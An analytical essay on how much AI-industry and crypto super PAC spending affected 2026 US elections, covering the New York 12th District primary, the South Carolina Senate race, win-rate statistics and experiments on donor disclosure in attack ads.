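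None of these figures measures the effect of a super PAC's television campaign in a House primary, or of any outside group's spending in a state legislative primary. The AI companies have cared most about those races, so any estimate of their spending's effect there is an extrapolation.

### New York's 12th District

The 12th District covers midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides, and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country. Jerry Nadler, who had represented the area since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. The winner of the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, was almost certain to take the seat.

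Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act. The act's safeguard rules concern catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, according to the Associated Press report *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version that became law. It still set out to keep Bores out of Congress.

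His strongest rival, Micah Lasher, was also a state assemblyman. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. During the campaign an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, and he couldn't.

Accounts of the money differ, mostly because reporters counted on different dates and included different groups. Six days before the vote, Brown and colleagues put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at $7.6 million. They put spending for him at more than $10 million, by groups that Anthropic partly funded, and said Public First had spent more than $6 million of its own through one subsidiary. The smaller figure probably covers one committee and the larger one several. (Anthropic's own gifts came with a ban on election use. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told the AP that the effort had raised $30 million from nongovernmental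 organisations before Anthropic gave anything.)

Sledge, working from the filings in October, found that the two networks had spent $21.3 million between them. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million of that, and Public First's side spent the other $13 million or so. Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, added $3.3 million through his super PAC, bringing the totals to roughly $16 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

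By June 3, the eight candidates had raised a total of $17.7 million, of which Bores raised only $3.7 million and Lasher $2.6 million. AI and crypto money from outside the campaigns came to about $228 per vote cast.

Much of the argument was about who was paying. Josh Vlasto, a co-leader of Leading the Future, said that Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. The network also called Bores's views extreme. His rivals raised the funding in debates, and Jack Schlossberg, another candidate and a grandson of John F. Kennedy, described the race as "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores's past work for the data company Palantir was a further weakness in a strongly anti-Trump district, though he said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. He answered that AI donors wanted to stop him because he had passed the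 country's strongest AI safety law.

The public polls, most of them by firms that work for Democrats, show two candidates rising together:

| Dates | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% |
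| March 9–13 | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| **June 23** | **Result** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** |

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates for AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the reaction to its attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. This fits Bird and Peress's finding about long-shot candidates, and the attacks probably did make Bores better known.

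But the polls don't show much more than that. Lasher, whom Leading the Future hadn't singled out, also rose. He gained 12 points to Bores's 15 between GQR's two polls, and 6 to Bores's 2 between Hart's two. Voters were leaving Schlossberg and undecided voters were choosing candidates, which usually helps the leading alternatives. The only poll with Bores in single digits dates from February, and by his own account the AI donors had already pledged $10 million against him when the race began.

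Lasher won by 41,940 votes to 37,637. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) called the race for him. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had endorsed him. He won easily on the Upper West Side, Nadler's old base, and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, which Bores represents in the Assembly. Bores did best in younger neighbourhoods.

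Bores lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes, so Leading the Future's ads would have had to move about 2,150 people from Bores to Lasher to decide the race. At $8 million, that is around $3,700 per person, a much higher price than the general-election estimates, so the ads plausibly could have decided it if nobody had replied.

Bores's supporters spent twice as much in response. Bird and Peress found that positive ads were only 59 to 72 percent as effective as attacks on a strong opponent. At that rate, $16 million of positive advertising is worth $10 million to $12 million of attacks, still more than Leading the Future spent. This rough estimate assumes that all of Bores's outside support was positive and that both sides paid the same for each viewer. It also leaves out any votes he lost because of who was supporting him. The attacks may also have done more damage than the super PAC model would predict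 if voters took them as ads for Lasher, who won 60 percent of the votes that didn't go to Bores. I think the ads roughly cancelled out, or helped Bores a little, and Lasher won because he had Nadler's base and the party's leading figures behind him.

The result is not a clean test of either network's message. The lawmaker targeted by Leading the Future lost, but the winner had co-sponsored the law the network opposed. Public First's candidate lost after about $13 million of support, but Carson had told Brown and colleagues a week earlier that Lasher was also very good on AI and that "We win either way". If that was true, the network spent its largest sum on a choice between two allies. A cleaner test would be a race in which the leading candidates disagreed about AI and only one side spent heavily.

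After the vote, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the result. The lack of celebration is weak evidence of that, because a super PAC has other reasons to keep quiet about beating a popular local Democrat.

### The March primaries

The networks had already spent smaller sums in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois, with more varied results. The table also includes the crypto network Fairshake.

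| Primary | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Texas 8th, Republican | Leading the Future: $500,000 for Jessica Steinmann | Won |
| Texas 10th, Republican | Leading the Future: $750,000 for Chris Gober | Won |
| North Carolina 1st, Republican | Leading the Future: $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Won |
| North Carolina, Democratic | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Led by just over 1,000 votes, pending a recount |
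| Illinois House, Democratic | Leading the Future: over $1 million for Melissa Bean | Won |
| Illinois House, Robin Kelly's seat, Democratic | Leading the Future: over $1 million for Jesse Jackson Jr.; Public First: about $1 million against him | Lost to Donna Miller |
| Illinois House, Danny Davis's seat, Democratic | Fairshake: nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford | Ford won |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic | Fairshake: over $10 million against Juliana Stratton | Stratton won |

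Leading the Future's three Republican wins on March 3 are weak evidence that its ads worked. Steinmann already had Donald Trump's endorsement, which probably helps a candidate more in a Texas Republican primary than $500,000 of television ads. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) treated the general elections in all three districts as nearly settled, though Democrats won 11 of North Carolina's 14 House seats in November. Fox News reported that two more Texans the network supported, Jace Yarbrough and Tom Sell, also won or reached a runoff. Three of Public First's Texas candidates, the Republicans Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, went to runoffs too.

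Foushee's race is the one where money is most likely to have made the difference. She was a sitting congresswoman, and she led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night. Public First's $1.6 million would account for that lead if it persuaded just over 500 people to switch from her opponent to her, at about $3,000 each. Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote in a Senate general election costs about $200, so the ads could have been far less efficient than that and still produced her lead. Nobody can show that they did, because there is no way to observe the same race without them.

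Bean and Jackson were both former members of Congress attempting a comeback in Illinois, and Leading the Future spent a little over $1 million supporting each. Bean won and Jackson lost. Public First's Democratic arm spent about as much against Jackson as Leading the Future spent for him, and as in a general election, spending that the other side matches should have very little effect. But Jackson had also pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, and he might have lost anyway because of it.

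Fairshake's campaign against Stratton, the lieutenant governor, was the most expensive failure. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reports that Fairshake spent more than $10 million attacking her, and that it and an allied group spent millions more promoting her main rivals, Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly. She won the nomination. Stratton had held statewide office for seven years, so an ad was unlikely to be the first thing voters heard about her. Supporting two rivals also split whatever votes the attacks took from her, so Bird and Peress's model predicts less damage, because neither rival gets the full benefit.

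Attack money didn't always fail in Illinois. Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, a state legislator who had supported crypto regulation, and he lost to Miller in the primary where Jackson also ran. But Ford, who had supported state regulation of both AI and crypto, won even though at least four other groups spent against him or for his opponents.

The ads in these races seldom mentioned AI or crypto. Most promised to stand up to Trump and defend liberal policies. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that voters were wary of the technology but didn't "know what to think yet", and had no clear signal of which candidate was the progressive on AI. A win in such a race is little evidence that voters shared the donors' views on regulation, because the ads seldom raised the subject.

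### State legislatures and Meta's money

Meta has aimed its election money at state politics in Texas and California. Judging how its committees' candidates fared would require the state filings for each race and each candidate's odds before the money arrived.

A company might prefer these races because a relatively small sum could shift the margin by several points. Suppose 20,000 people vote in a primary for a state legislative seat. Moving 500 of them from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 1,000 votes, or five points. Even at $500 per vote, two and a half times the Senate estimate, that would cost $250,000. The $21.3 million that the two AI networks spent on Bores would pay for 85 such campaigns.

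Reaching those voters is harder than the sum implies. Most of the districts are smaller than House districts, so broadcast ads usually waste even more money, and outside groups have to rely more on mail, streaming and canvassing. The mail experiments in state races found little lasting effect, though those were general elections. A candidate in such a small district can also visit a large share of the voters in person, which a super PAC can't do for her.

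Candidates have sometimes won state races despite industry opposition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He campaigned against AI super PACs and what he called tech oligarch money, and in June he won his primary for the state Senate. Axios quotes him as saying he plans to keep working on AI policy there.

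## What the 2026 win rates show and hide

After the November elections, a spokesman for Fairshake told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92 percent. The AI networks had similar win rates by the summer. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted 28 candidates with Leading the Future's support in early July. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Alex Bores had lost.

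Win rates depend mainly on which races a group enters. If a super PAC spends $150,000 on each of 50 incumbents in safe seats, it will finish with about 50 wins, whether or not its ads persuaded anyone. Because of this selection effect, the wins are not evidence that the group helped, since it picked those candidates partly because they were likely to win.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that crypto groups use a "back the winners" strategy to reward loyal lawmakers and pad their records. White gives the example of Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, which endorsed 39 candidates in 2024. Of these, 32 were incumbents, and 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

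A low win rate needs the same caution. *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidates won one of 21 races this year, but it would be odd to conclude that his money caused the other 20 losses.

### Added wins

A better measure is the number of races the money changed:

added wins = sum over all races of [P(win with the money) − P(win without it)]

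P is the candidate's chance of winning, estimated before the vote. If ads raise that chance from 50 to 60 percent, the race contributes 0.1 added wins, even if she loses. If they raise it from 99.4 to 99.7 percent, the race contributes 0.003, although a scorecard would count her victory as a full win.

Those two cases roughly match the research on television ads. A lead of 1,000 airings in a House race moves the margin by about 1.7 points. If final margins differ from forecasts with a standard deviation of 6 points (an illustrative figure), that lead raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 61 percent in a tied race, but only from 99.4 to 99.7 percent in a race she is already expected to win by 15 points. A group would have to buy the same ads in about 30 of the safer races to add as many expected wins as in one tied race.

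Nobody observes P(win without the money), so it has to be estimated. By White's classification, the Fairshake network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. That total, 84 of 92, differs slightly from the spokesman's count. The table compares this record with the one expected of a group whose money had no effect, using illustrative baseline win rates of 98 percent for favourites and 50 percent for competitive races.

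| Fairshake's races | Number | Chance of winning without the money | Expected wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was favoured | 74 | 98% | 72.5 | 74 |
| Contested | 18 | 50% | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | | 81.5 | 84 |

Fairshake finished 2.5 wins above the total expected for a group whose ads had no effect. The variance of such a group's win total is 74 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 18 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5.95, so the standard deviation is about 2.4. Fairshake's result is therefore about one standard deviation above the baseline, and such a group would do at least that well about one time in five.

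The estimate depends heavily on the win rate assumed for favourites. If that rate is 95 percent instead of 98, the expected total drops to 79.3 wins and the apparent added wins nearly double, to 4.7. The contested races are more informative, but there are too few of them. Fairshake won one more than half, and chance alone could move that count by four either way. Even if its ads had raised its chance of winning each contested race by 11 percentage points, they would have added only two wins. Detecting an effect of that size at two standard errors would take about 80 toss-up races.

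Fairshake's record is strongest in the primaries. It won only one of its four contested general elections, so it must have won nine of the other 14 contests, nearly all of them presumably primaries. If those were two-way races between equally strong candidates, picking at random would produce about seven wins. With three equally strong candidates in each race, it would produce between four and five, and nine would be hard to attribute to luck. But a network with good polling doesn't pick at random, so some of the nine wins probably also reflect Fairshake's choice of candidates who were already likely to win.

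Sorting races by rating can also understate the effect of spending. Raters update their ratings during the campaign, so if a group's early spending turns a close race into a comfortable one, the group will look as though it backed a sure winner. Using the rating from just before the group began spending avoids this problem.

### The AI networks' record

The same arithmetic applies to Leading the Future's 25 wins in 26 primaries. If every candidate it backed had a 95 percent chance without its help, they should have won 24.7 primaries on average, so the money added about 0.3 wins. If instead 20 were near-certain to win and six were in coin-flip contests, they should have won about 22.4, and the money may have added two or three. The answer depends on how many of the primaries were competitive, and some clearly were. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission, the network's Republican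 arm, paid for nearly half of all the advertising for Chris Gober in a crowded Texas primary. The money is much more likely to have added a win there than in a race where an incumbent had no serious challenger.

A primary winner may also lose the general election. Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina was one of Leading the Future's 25 winners in July but lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, in November.

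Very little AI money went to general elections that were in doubt. About $25 million of the AI super PACs' $79 million went to the New York primary. Sledge calculated at the end of October that only 5 percent of the two main networks' direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on general elections, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's summary of WIRED's post-election report.

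Sledge argues that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was and avoided races where their support might hurt. The pattern also fits a group that cares more about friendly relations with sitting lawmakers than who wins close races. A shortage of money doesn't explain it, because Leading the Future's main committee held $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and the network had just over $20 million left after the election.

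The table uses White's race-by-race count to list the competitive races with AI money that had a winner by the morning after the vote. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks.

| Race | AI money | Party it helped | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million | Republican | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Republican | Lost |
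| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Republican | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Republican | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000, including Alliance for a Better Future | Republican | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 (primary) | Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 (primary) | Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Democratic | Won |
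| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 (primary) | Republican | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000; You Can Push Back, $977,000 (primary) | Democratic | Won |

Party explains almost all of these results. The AI groups helped Republicans in eight races and won one, in Nebraska, where the opponent was an independent. They helped Democrats in two and won both. What a group wanted Congress to do about AI made no visible difference, since Public First lost with a Republican in Alabama and won with a Democrat in Colorado. Most Republicans supported by either camp also lost in Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan reports as well.

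The spending must have added few wins in this group of races. If the seven races with general-election money were each tied beforehand, and all the money bought unanswered ads at $200 per vote (the estimate for Senate races), typical midterm turnouts imply about half an added win in total, split evenly between the two parties. South Carolina accounts for 0.15 of a win, the House races in Colorado and North Carolina for 0.13 each, Maine for 0.08, and the other three Senate races for 0.03 together. These assumptions favor the spenders, because opponents did reply and some of the money paid for primary ads.

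### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The largest of these bets was on the Senate race in South Carolina. Senator Lindsey Graham won the Republican nomination in June and died on July 11. The governor appointed his sister Darline, who ran the state's Commission for the Blind, to serve out his term, and Donald Trump backed her for the next one. Forecasters initially considered the seat safely Republican. Trump had won the state by 17.9 points in 2024 and Lindsey Graham by 10.3 in 2020, according to Silverman and Frank's *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*.

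Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on her behalf, according to Stan, or nearly $4.1 million by White's count on the morning after the election. Both figures include ads for the August primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her by 91,810 votes, 51.1 percent to 46.6 percent.

At $200 per vote, $4.8 million buys about 24,000 votes. If all of those people would otherwise have voted for Andrews, the ads narrowed the margin by 48,000, and Graham would have lost by about 140,000 without them. To save the seat, the ads would have had to win over about 70,000 people, at about $69 each. That is roughly a third of the estimated price, so the ads would still have fallen short if the true price were half the estimate. Even the 24,000 figure assumes that Andrews's side never replied, none of the money went to the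 runoff, and a super PAC paid no more for air time than candidates do.

Spending could more easily have changed the result in the runoff. Graham beat Representative Ralph Norman with 52.5 percent of nearly 369,000 votes, according to News From The States' *A by-the-numbers look at Darline Graham's runoff win* (2026), and would have lost if about 9,200 of her voters had switched. American Mission probably spent less than $1.2 million on runoff ads, since an earlier snapshot of Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker, showed that amount for the runoff and general election together. At the Senate price, $1.2 million would yield 6,000 votes. Ads may have more effect in a primary, so the spending could have decided the nomination. But Trump's endorsement is a likelier reason for Graham's win, and the two candidates' own campaigns spent more than $5 million on ads, according to Axios' *Darline Graham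 wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026).

If it did decide the nomination, Leading the Future may have paid to lose a seat. Every other Republican running statewide in the races below won:

| South Carolina, November 2026 | Republican | Democrat | Republican margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state | 53.0% | 47.0% | +6.0 |
| Attorney general | 52.3% | 47.6% | +4.7 |
| Governor | 51.6% | 47.1% | +4.5 |
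| Superintendent of education | 51.0% | 48.2% | +2.8 |
| US House, all seven districts | 50.7% | 48.1% | +2.6 |
| **US Senate** | **46.6%** | **51.1%** | **−4.5** |

Norman might have done no better, but a nominee who ran level with the rest of the ticket would have held the seat.

### Separating the money from the national swing

Democrats flipped eight Senate seats in states that Trump had carried in 2024. In a year like that, Republicans in close races lose no matter who pays for their ads. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races the same night.

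The general-election results do little to settle whether voters were punishing heavy tech spending or the groups had simply opposed strong candidates. White writes that the spring primaries had left this unclear and that November gave "a clearer answer". But in the 12 competitive races on White's first list, which includes those with only crypto money, the Republican lost 11. The crypto and AI groups lost nine and had money on both sides in a tenth race. Most of the groups' record reflects the Republicans' losses, and it would have looked much the same if voters had never heard of the donors.

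Comparing Graham with other Republicans on the South Carolina ballot is one way to remove the effect of the national swing, because they all faced the same national mood. Graham received about 99,000 fewer votes than the party's candidate for governor, a gap four times as large as the number of votes her AI money could plausibly have bought. The swing made the race close, and Graham lost it because of something specific to the Senate contest.

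The AI money might explain part of the gap, but so might many other things. Voters and reporters had questioned Graham's qualifications, and she had never run for office. Andrews had deliberately courted Republicans, and about one in ten of Trump's 2024 voters chose her. We can't divide the gap among these causes with only one Senate race.

A proper test would use many races and compare vote shares, which contain much more information than wins. It would match each Republican who had AI industry support with unsupported Republicans in districts with the same 2024 presidential vote, the same rating before the spending began and the same incumbency status, then compare how far each fell short of Trump's share. Repeating this for Democrats would show whether the money helped or hurt candidates in both parties. A penalty only among Republicans would suggest that the cause was the party or the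 kind of Republican the groups picked.

Detecting a small effect by comparing supported candidates with similar unsupported ones would take many races. If similar candidates' results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, a one-point effect would be two standard errors from zero only with about 70 candidates in each group. The AI groups spent in far fewer contested races in 2026. They could run a better test by randomly choosing which of several similar candidates to support, or which media markets get the ads first, as in the 2006 Texas experiment.

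### The networks' accounts of their success

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in July that the network was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Wins in safe seats do little to support this, because those candidates would have been in Congress anyway. The claim is more plausible for open primaries such as Gober's. Fox News reported that the network had picked candidates in three more Republican primaries, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, and described all three seats as reliably Republican. Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates. One of them, Aaron Flint in Montana, was in a race that was still too close to call the morning after the general election, which suggests that the swing reached even seats that had looked safe.

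The November results are weak evidence for Public First's claim that they were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive general election, so it had little to lose in November, and the Republican Public First backed in Alabama lost in a district that had been redrawn to favour his party. The best evidence for Public First is Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost. At $200 per vote, that would account for about 3,000 votes, and a Democrat was likely to do well there without it.

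White prefers to count dollars instead of races, which makes the record look much worse. In *Election results*, White found that crypto and AI money had achieved its aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the dollars were on the winning side. In the competitive general elections, the groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side. Counting dollars stops a group from raising its win rate with cheap wins, but it can understate the group's success, because groups spend most where their candidate is in trouble. It also lets one race dominate the total, and about $64 million of that $74.7 million was crypto money spent in the Ohio Senate race.

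None of these counts measures whether the winner is useful to the donor. Micah Lasher, who won the New York primary, told the rival AI companies on election night, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

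## What happens when voters learn who paid

Darline Graham's loss can't show how much her AI money hurt her, because too much else about her race was unusual. Experiments avoid that problem by showing randomly chosen people the same ad and changing only the sponsor's name or what viewers learn about the donors. The results suggest that an unknown group can attack a candidate more effectively than the candidate's opponent can, and that naming the group's big donors removes some of that advantage. So far, disclosure has only weakened attack ads, not made them harm the side that paid for them.

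### Attacks from a group nobody knows

Voters tend to think less of a candidate who runs an attack ad in her own name, which offsets part of what she gains by hurting her opponent. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov reported in 2012 that this backlash is smaller when an unknown independent group runs the ad. *Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky 2015) reports three experiments that varied only the sponsor of a negative ad. Candidates did better when a party or, especially, a group ran the attack for them.

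Dowling and Wichowsky think the most likely reason is that many voters don't connect a candidate with an ad that someone else paid for. Viewers who dislike the attack then have no candidate to blame. They can blame the group, but a super PAC doesn't need voters to like it and can run its next campaign under another name.

Bird and Peress found that attack ads raise the attacker's own support, which weakens the case for using an unknown group, since a candidate misses that benefit if a group attacks for her. People in these experiments see one ad and answer questions soon afterwards, while Bird and Peress measured weeks of advertising. There is good evidence that the unknown group has an advantage at first, but nobody has shown how much of it lasts through a campaign.

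An unfamiliar sponsor may also get a hearing from people who would dismiss a partisan one. In three experiments reported in *Online political adverts*, Stafford and colleagues (2024) found that people responded more warmly to a message from the other political side when the sender looked non-partisan. The AI networks' committee names hide an industry rather than a party, and the networks gain less from this effect than they might because ads like American Mission's "MAGA warrior" spot give partisans messages they already favor.

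### What naming the donors does

When the Supreme Court lifted the limits on outside spending, it relied on disclosure to keep voters informed. Dowling and Wichowsky tested the effect of disclosure in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013) by varying how much participants learned about who was behind an unknown group's attack ad. Participants who learned about the donors supported the attacked candidate more. Telling participants that the group kept its donors secret also hurt the group's credibility, and Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) described this as the larger effect.

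*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler 2015) varied the sponsor of a fictional ad, whether the sponsoring group had large or small donors, and whether viewers learned about the donors from a news report or from a disclaimer in the ad. The unknown group's ad was more effective than the candidate's own, but the two were equally effective once viewers knew who the donors were. Groups with small donors did no better than groups with large ones. That is a little surprising if viewers were reacting to wealth, and it suggests that a group such as Guardrails Alliance can't count on voters being more accepting of its money because tech workers support it.

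Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) ran the most detailed test of disclaimers in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*. They recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants read about an invented state senate race between an incumbent and a challenger and rated both candidates on a five-point scale. They then watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent, which ended with one of several disclaimers, and rated the candidates again.

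| Disclaimer on the ad | Fall in Erickson's rating | Support for Erickson in the vote question |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 1 point | Comparison group |
| Standard wording: a group called USA Forward paid | More than 1 point; not significantly different from no disclaimer | Not significantly different from no disclaimer |
| USA Forward paid and "does not disclose the identity of its donors" | More than 1 point | Significantly lower than with the candidate or top-donor wording |
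| Cook paid for and approved the ad | Smallest fall; significantly smaller than with no disclaimer | Among the highest, but not significantly different from no disclaimer or the standard wording |
| USA Forward paid, with four top donors and their gifts | Smaller fall, but not significantly different from no disclaimer | About the same as when Cook paid |

Dowling and colleagues conclude that listing top donors in the ad, as Massachusetts requires, may be an effective reform, but their evidence is thin. Federal ads already carry the standard wording, so the useful comparison is between that wording and the donor list, and the difference in votes was not significant. Both significant differences on the vote question involve people who saw the "does not disclose" version, so one unusually low result in that group could have produced both. Viewers rated USA Forward lowest when they saw its donors,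 but not significantly lower than with either of the other two group disclaimers.

The experiment could also have missed a real effect. It tested seven versions of the ad (the paper reports five), so about 290 people saw each one if the groups were equal. Only 16 percent of all participants chose Erickson. With those numbers, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a gap under about 6 points would not be statistically significant. Donor information could change a vote share by two or three points, enough to decide many races, and a test this size would probably not detect it.

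The attack ad hurt Erickson whichever disclaimer viewers saw. Erickson lost more than a point on a five-point scale even when viewers had just read that a few donors had given the group millions. Disclosure reduced what a super PAC would gain from such an ad, but most of the gain remained.

The donors in the experiment were also invented, with names like Ted Clayton, the MFG Corporation and Telanova Technologies, so participants could react to the size of the gifts but could not have already disliked the givers. An ad whose disclaimer named the president of OpenAI might lose more of its effect, or lose none if viewers didn't recognise him. No published experiment appears to have tested AI donors on voters who also knew the candidates' parties.

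The results may not fully carry over to 2026 for several other reasons. All three earlier studies of donors and sponsors also used Mechanical Turk, so any quirks of its workers could affect all three. The ad used by Dowling and colleagues criticised Erickson's "special interests", which may have made every viewer think about money and hidden the differences between disclaimers. Most of the research also tests attack ads, while much of the AI networks' advertising promoted a favoured candidate. Viewers can easily connect a candidate with an ad praising her, so anger at its sponsor may hurt her more than if the ad had attacked her opponent.

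Viewers also have to notice and understand the disclaimer. Lesenyie ran randomised experiments on the disclosure wording that different states require, and reports in a University of California policy brief that in most cases an ad with the standard disclaimer did no better or worse than an ad with none. More informative notices can at least get people's attention. In *Shielding citizens?*, an online experiment with 1,331 people, two kinds of notice drawn from European and American proposals made participants more aware that an ad was trying to persuade them, though people can know this and still believe the ad.

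In the 2014 state races, Dowling and colleagues note, nonprofits that hid their donors were on the winning side 63 percent of the time, compared with just under half for all independent groups. That could be a sign that secrecy helps, but those nonprofits may simply have picked safer races.

### When a weaker ad becomes a backlash

A candidate loses a vote over her donors only if the voter notices who paid, knows what the donor stands for, dislikes it, and is willing to abandon the candidate because of it.

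In the spring of 2026 few voters knew who the AI donors were. In April the polling firm Public First, which is unrelated to the super PAC network of that name, surveyed 2,035 adults for the POLITICO Poll. According to Politico's article, reproduced in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future and 3 percent of Fairshake. By comparison, 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association and 36 percent of Planned Parenthood's political arm. Asked which industry was spending most on the midterms, 29 percent wrongly named oil and gas, more than chose AI and tech or crypto.

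Pollsters found dislike more easily, at least when they supplied the information themselves. Respondents were much less likely to choose a hypothetical candidate supported by a group that wants looser AI rules than one supported by a group that wants stricter rules. That fits the public's general wariness of AI, and Politico's reporters took it as a sign that heavy spending might provoke a backlash.

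The match-up can't show that the money would lose anyone votes. The question told every respondent who supported whom, so it skipped the two steps voters are least likely to take on their own, noticing the money and knowing who it came from. It also gave both candidates a rich backer, so it can't show whether a candidate with AI money does worse than one with none. And people may have picked the second candidate because they assumed he shared his backers' views. In that case the answers measure support for stricter rules, which voters could hold without minding the money.

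Separating those explanations would take a more detailed experiment. Pollsters could describe a candidate who favours light regulation and tell only half of the respondents that an AI group is spending for her. Repeating this with a candidate who favours strict rules would show whether the donor affects support separately from the policy. Respondents would also need to see each candidate's party, because a Republican who dislikes Leading the Future may still prefer the Republican it backs to any Democrat.

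A second poll has the same weakness, and its sponsor has a stake in the result. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against Leading the Future, paid the firm Data for Progress to survey more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Bot Mutiny reports that about three-quarters said they were less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Both people who would never have voted for the candidate and people who will vote for her anyway can give that answer, so the result is almost no guide to how many votes would change.

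Party loyalty is the strongest protection for a candidate with unpopular donors, but it doesn't help in primaries, where a Democrat who objects to a candidate's AI money can choose another Democrat without hurting the party. Disclosure should therefore do the most damage in primaries, where most of the AI networks' money went. In New York's 12th District, voters heard about the donors constantly, but AI money was on both sides, so the result can't show how much either set of donors hurt its own side.

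A rough calculation shows how much depends on voters finding out:

share of her supporters lost = share who notice who paid × share of those who know the donor × share of those who dislike it × share of those who switch

Suppose a House candidate has 150,000 supporters in a district where 300,000 people vote. Of those supporters, 30 percent notice who paid for her ads, 9 percent of those know the group, 60 percent of those dislike it, and 10 percent of those change their vote. Only the 9 percent comes from data. She loses about 240 votes, while a lead of 1,000 airings would gain her around 2,500, so the ads still help her considerably. But suppose her opponent spends heavily to tell voters about the donors, and 60 percent of her supporters now notice who paid and 60 percent of those know the group. If the other percentages stay the same, she loses about 3,200 votes, which is more than the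 ads gained her.

The committees' own ads gave voters very little help in learning who paid for them, so the opponent has to supply most of that information. The opponent also has to judge whether AI money is a better subject for an ad than prices or abortion. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who favours AI regulation, told Politico that his party's best approach was "to make their spending an issue".

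### How the money stays out of sight

Koltai reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that ads from both networks often didn't mention AI. For example, Public First's Republican and Democratic arms ran ads in Texas for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. Neither ad mentioned AI, and each took the position on Trump that suited its audience, as Leading the Future's ads did.

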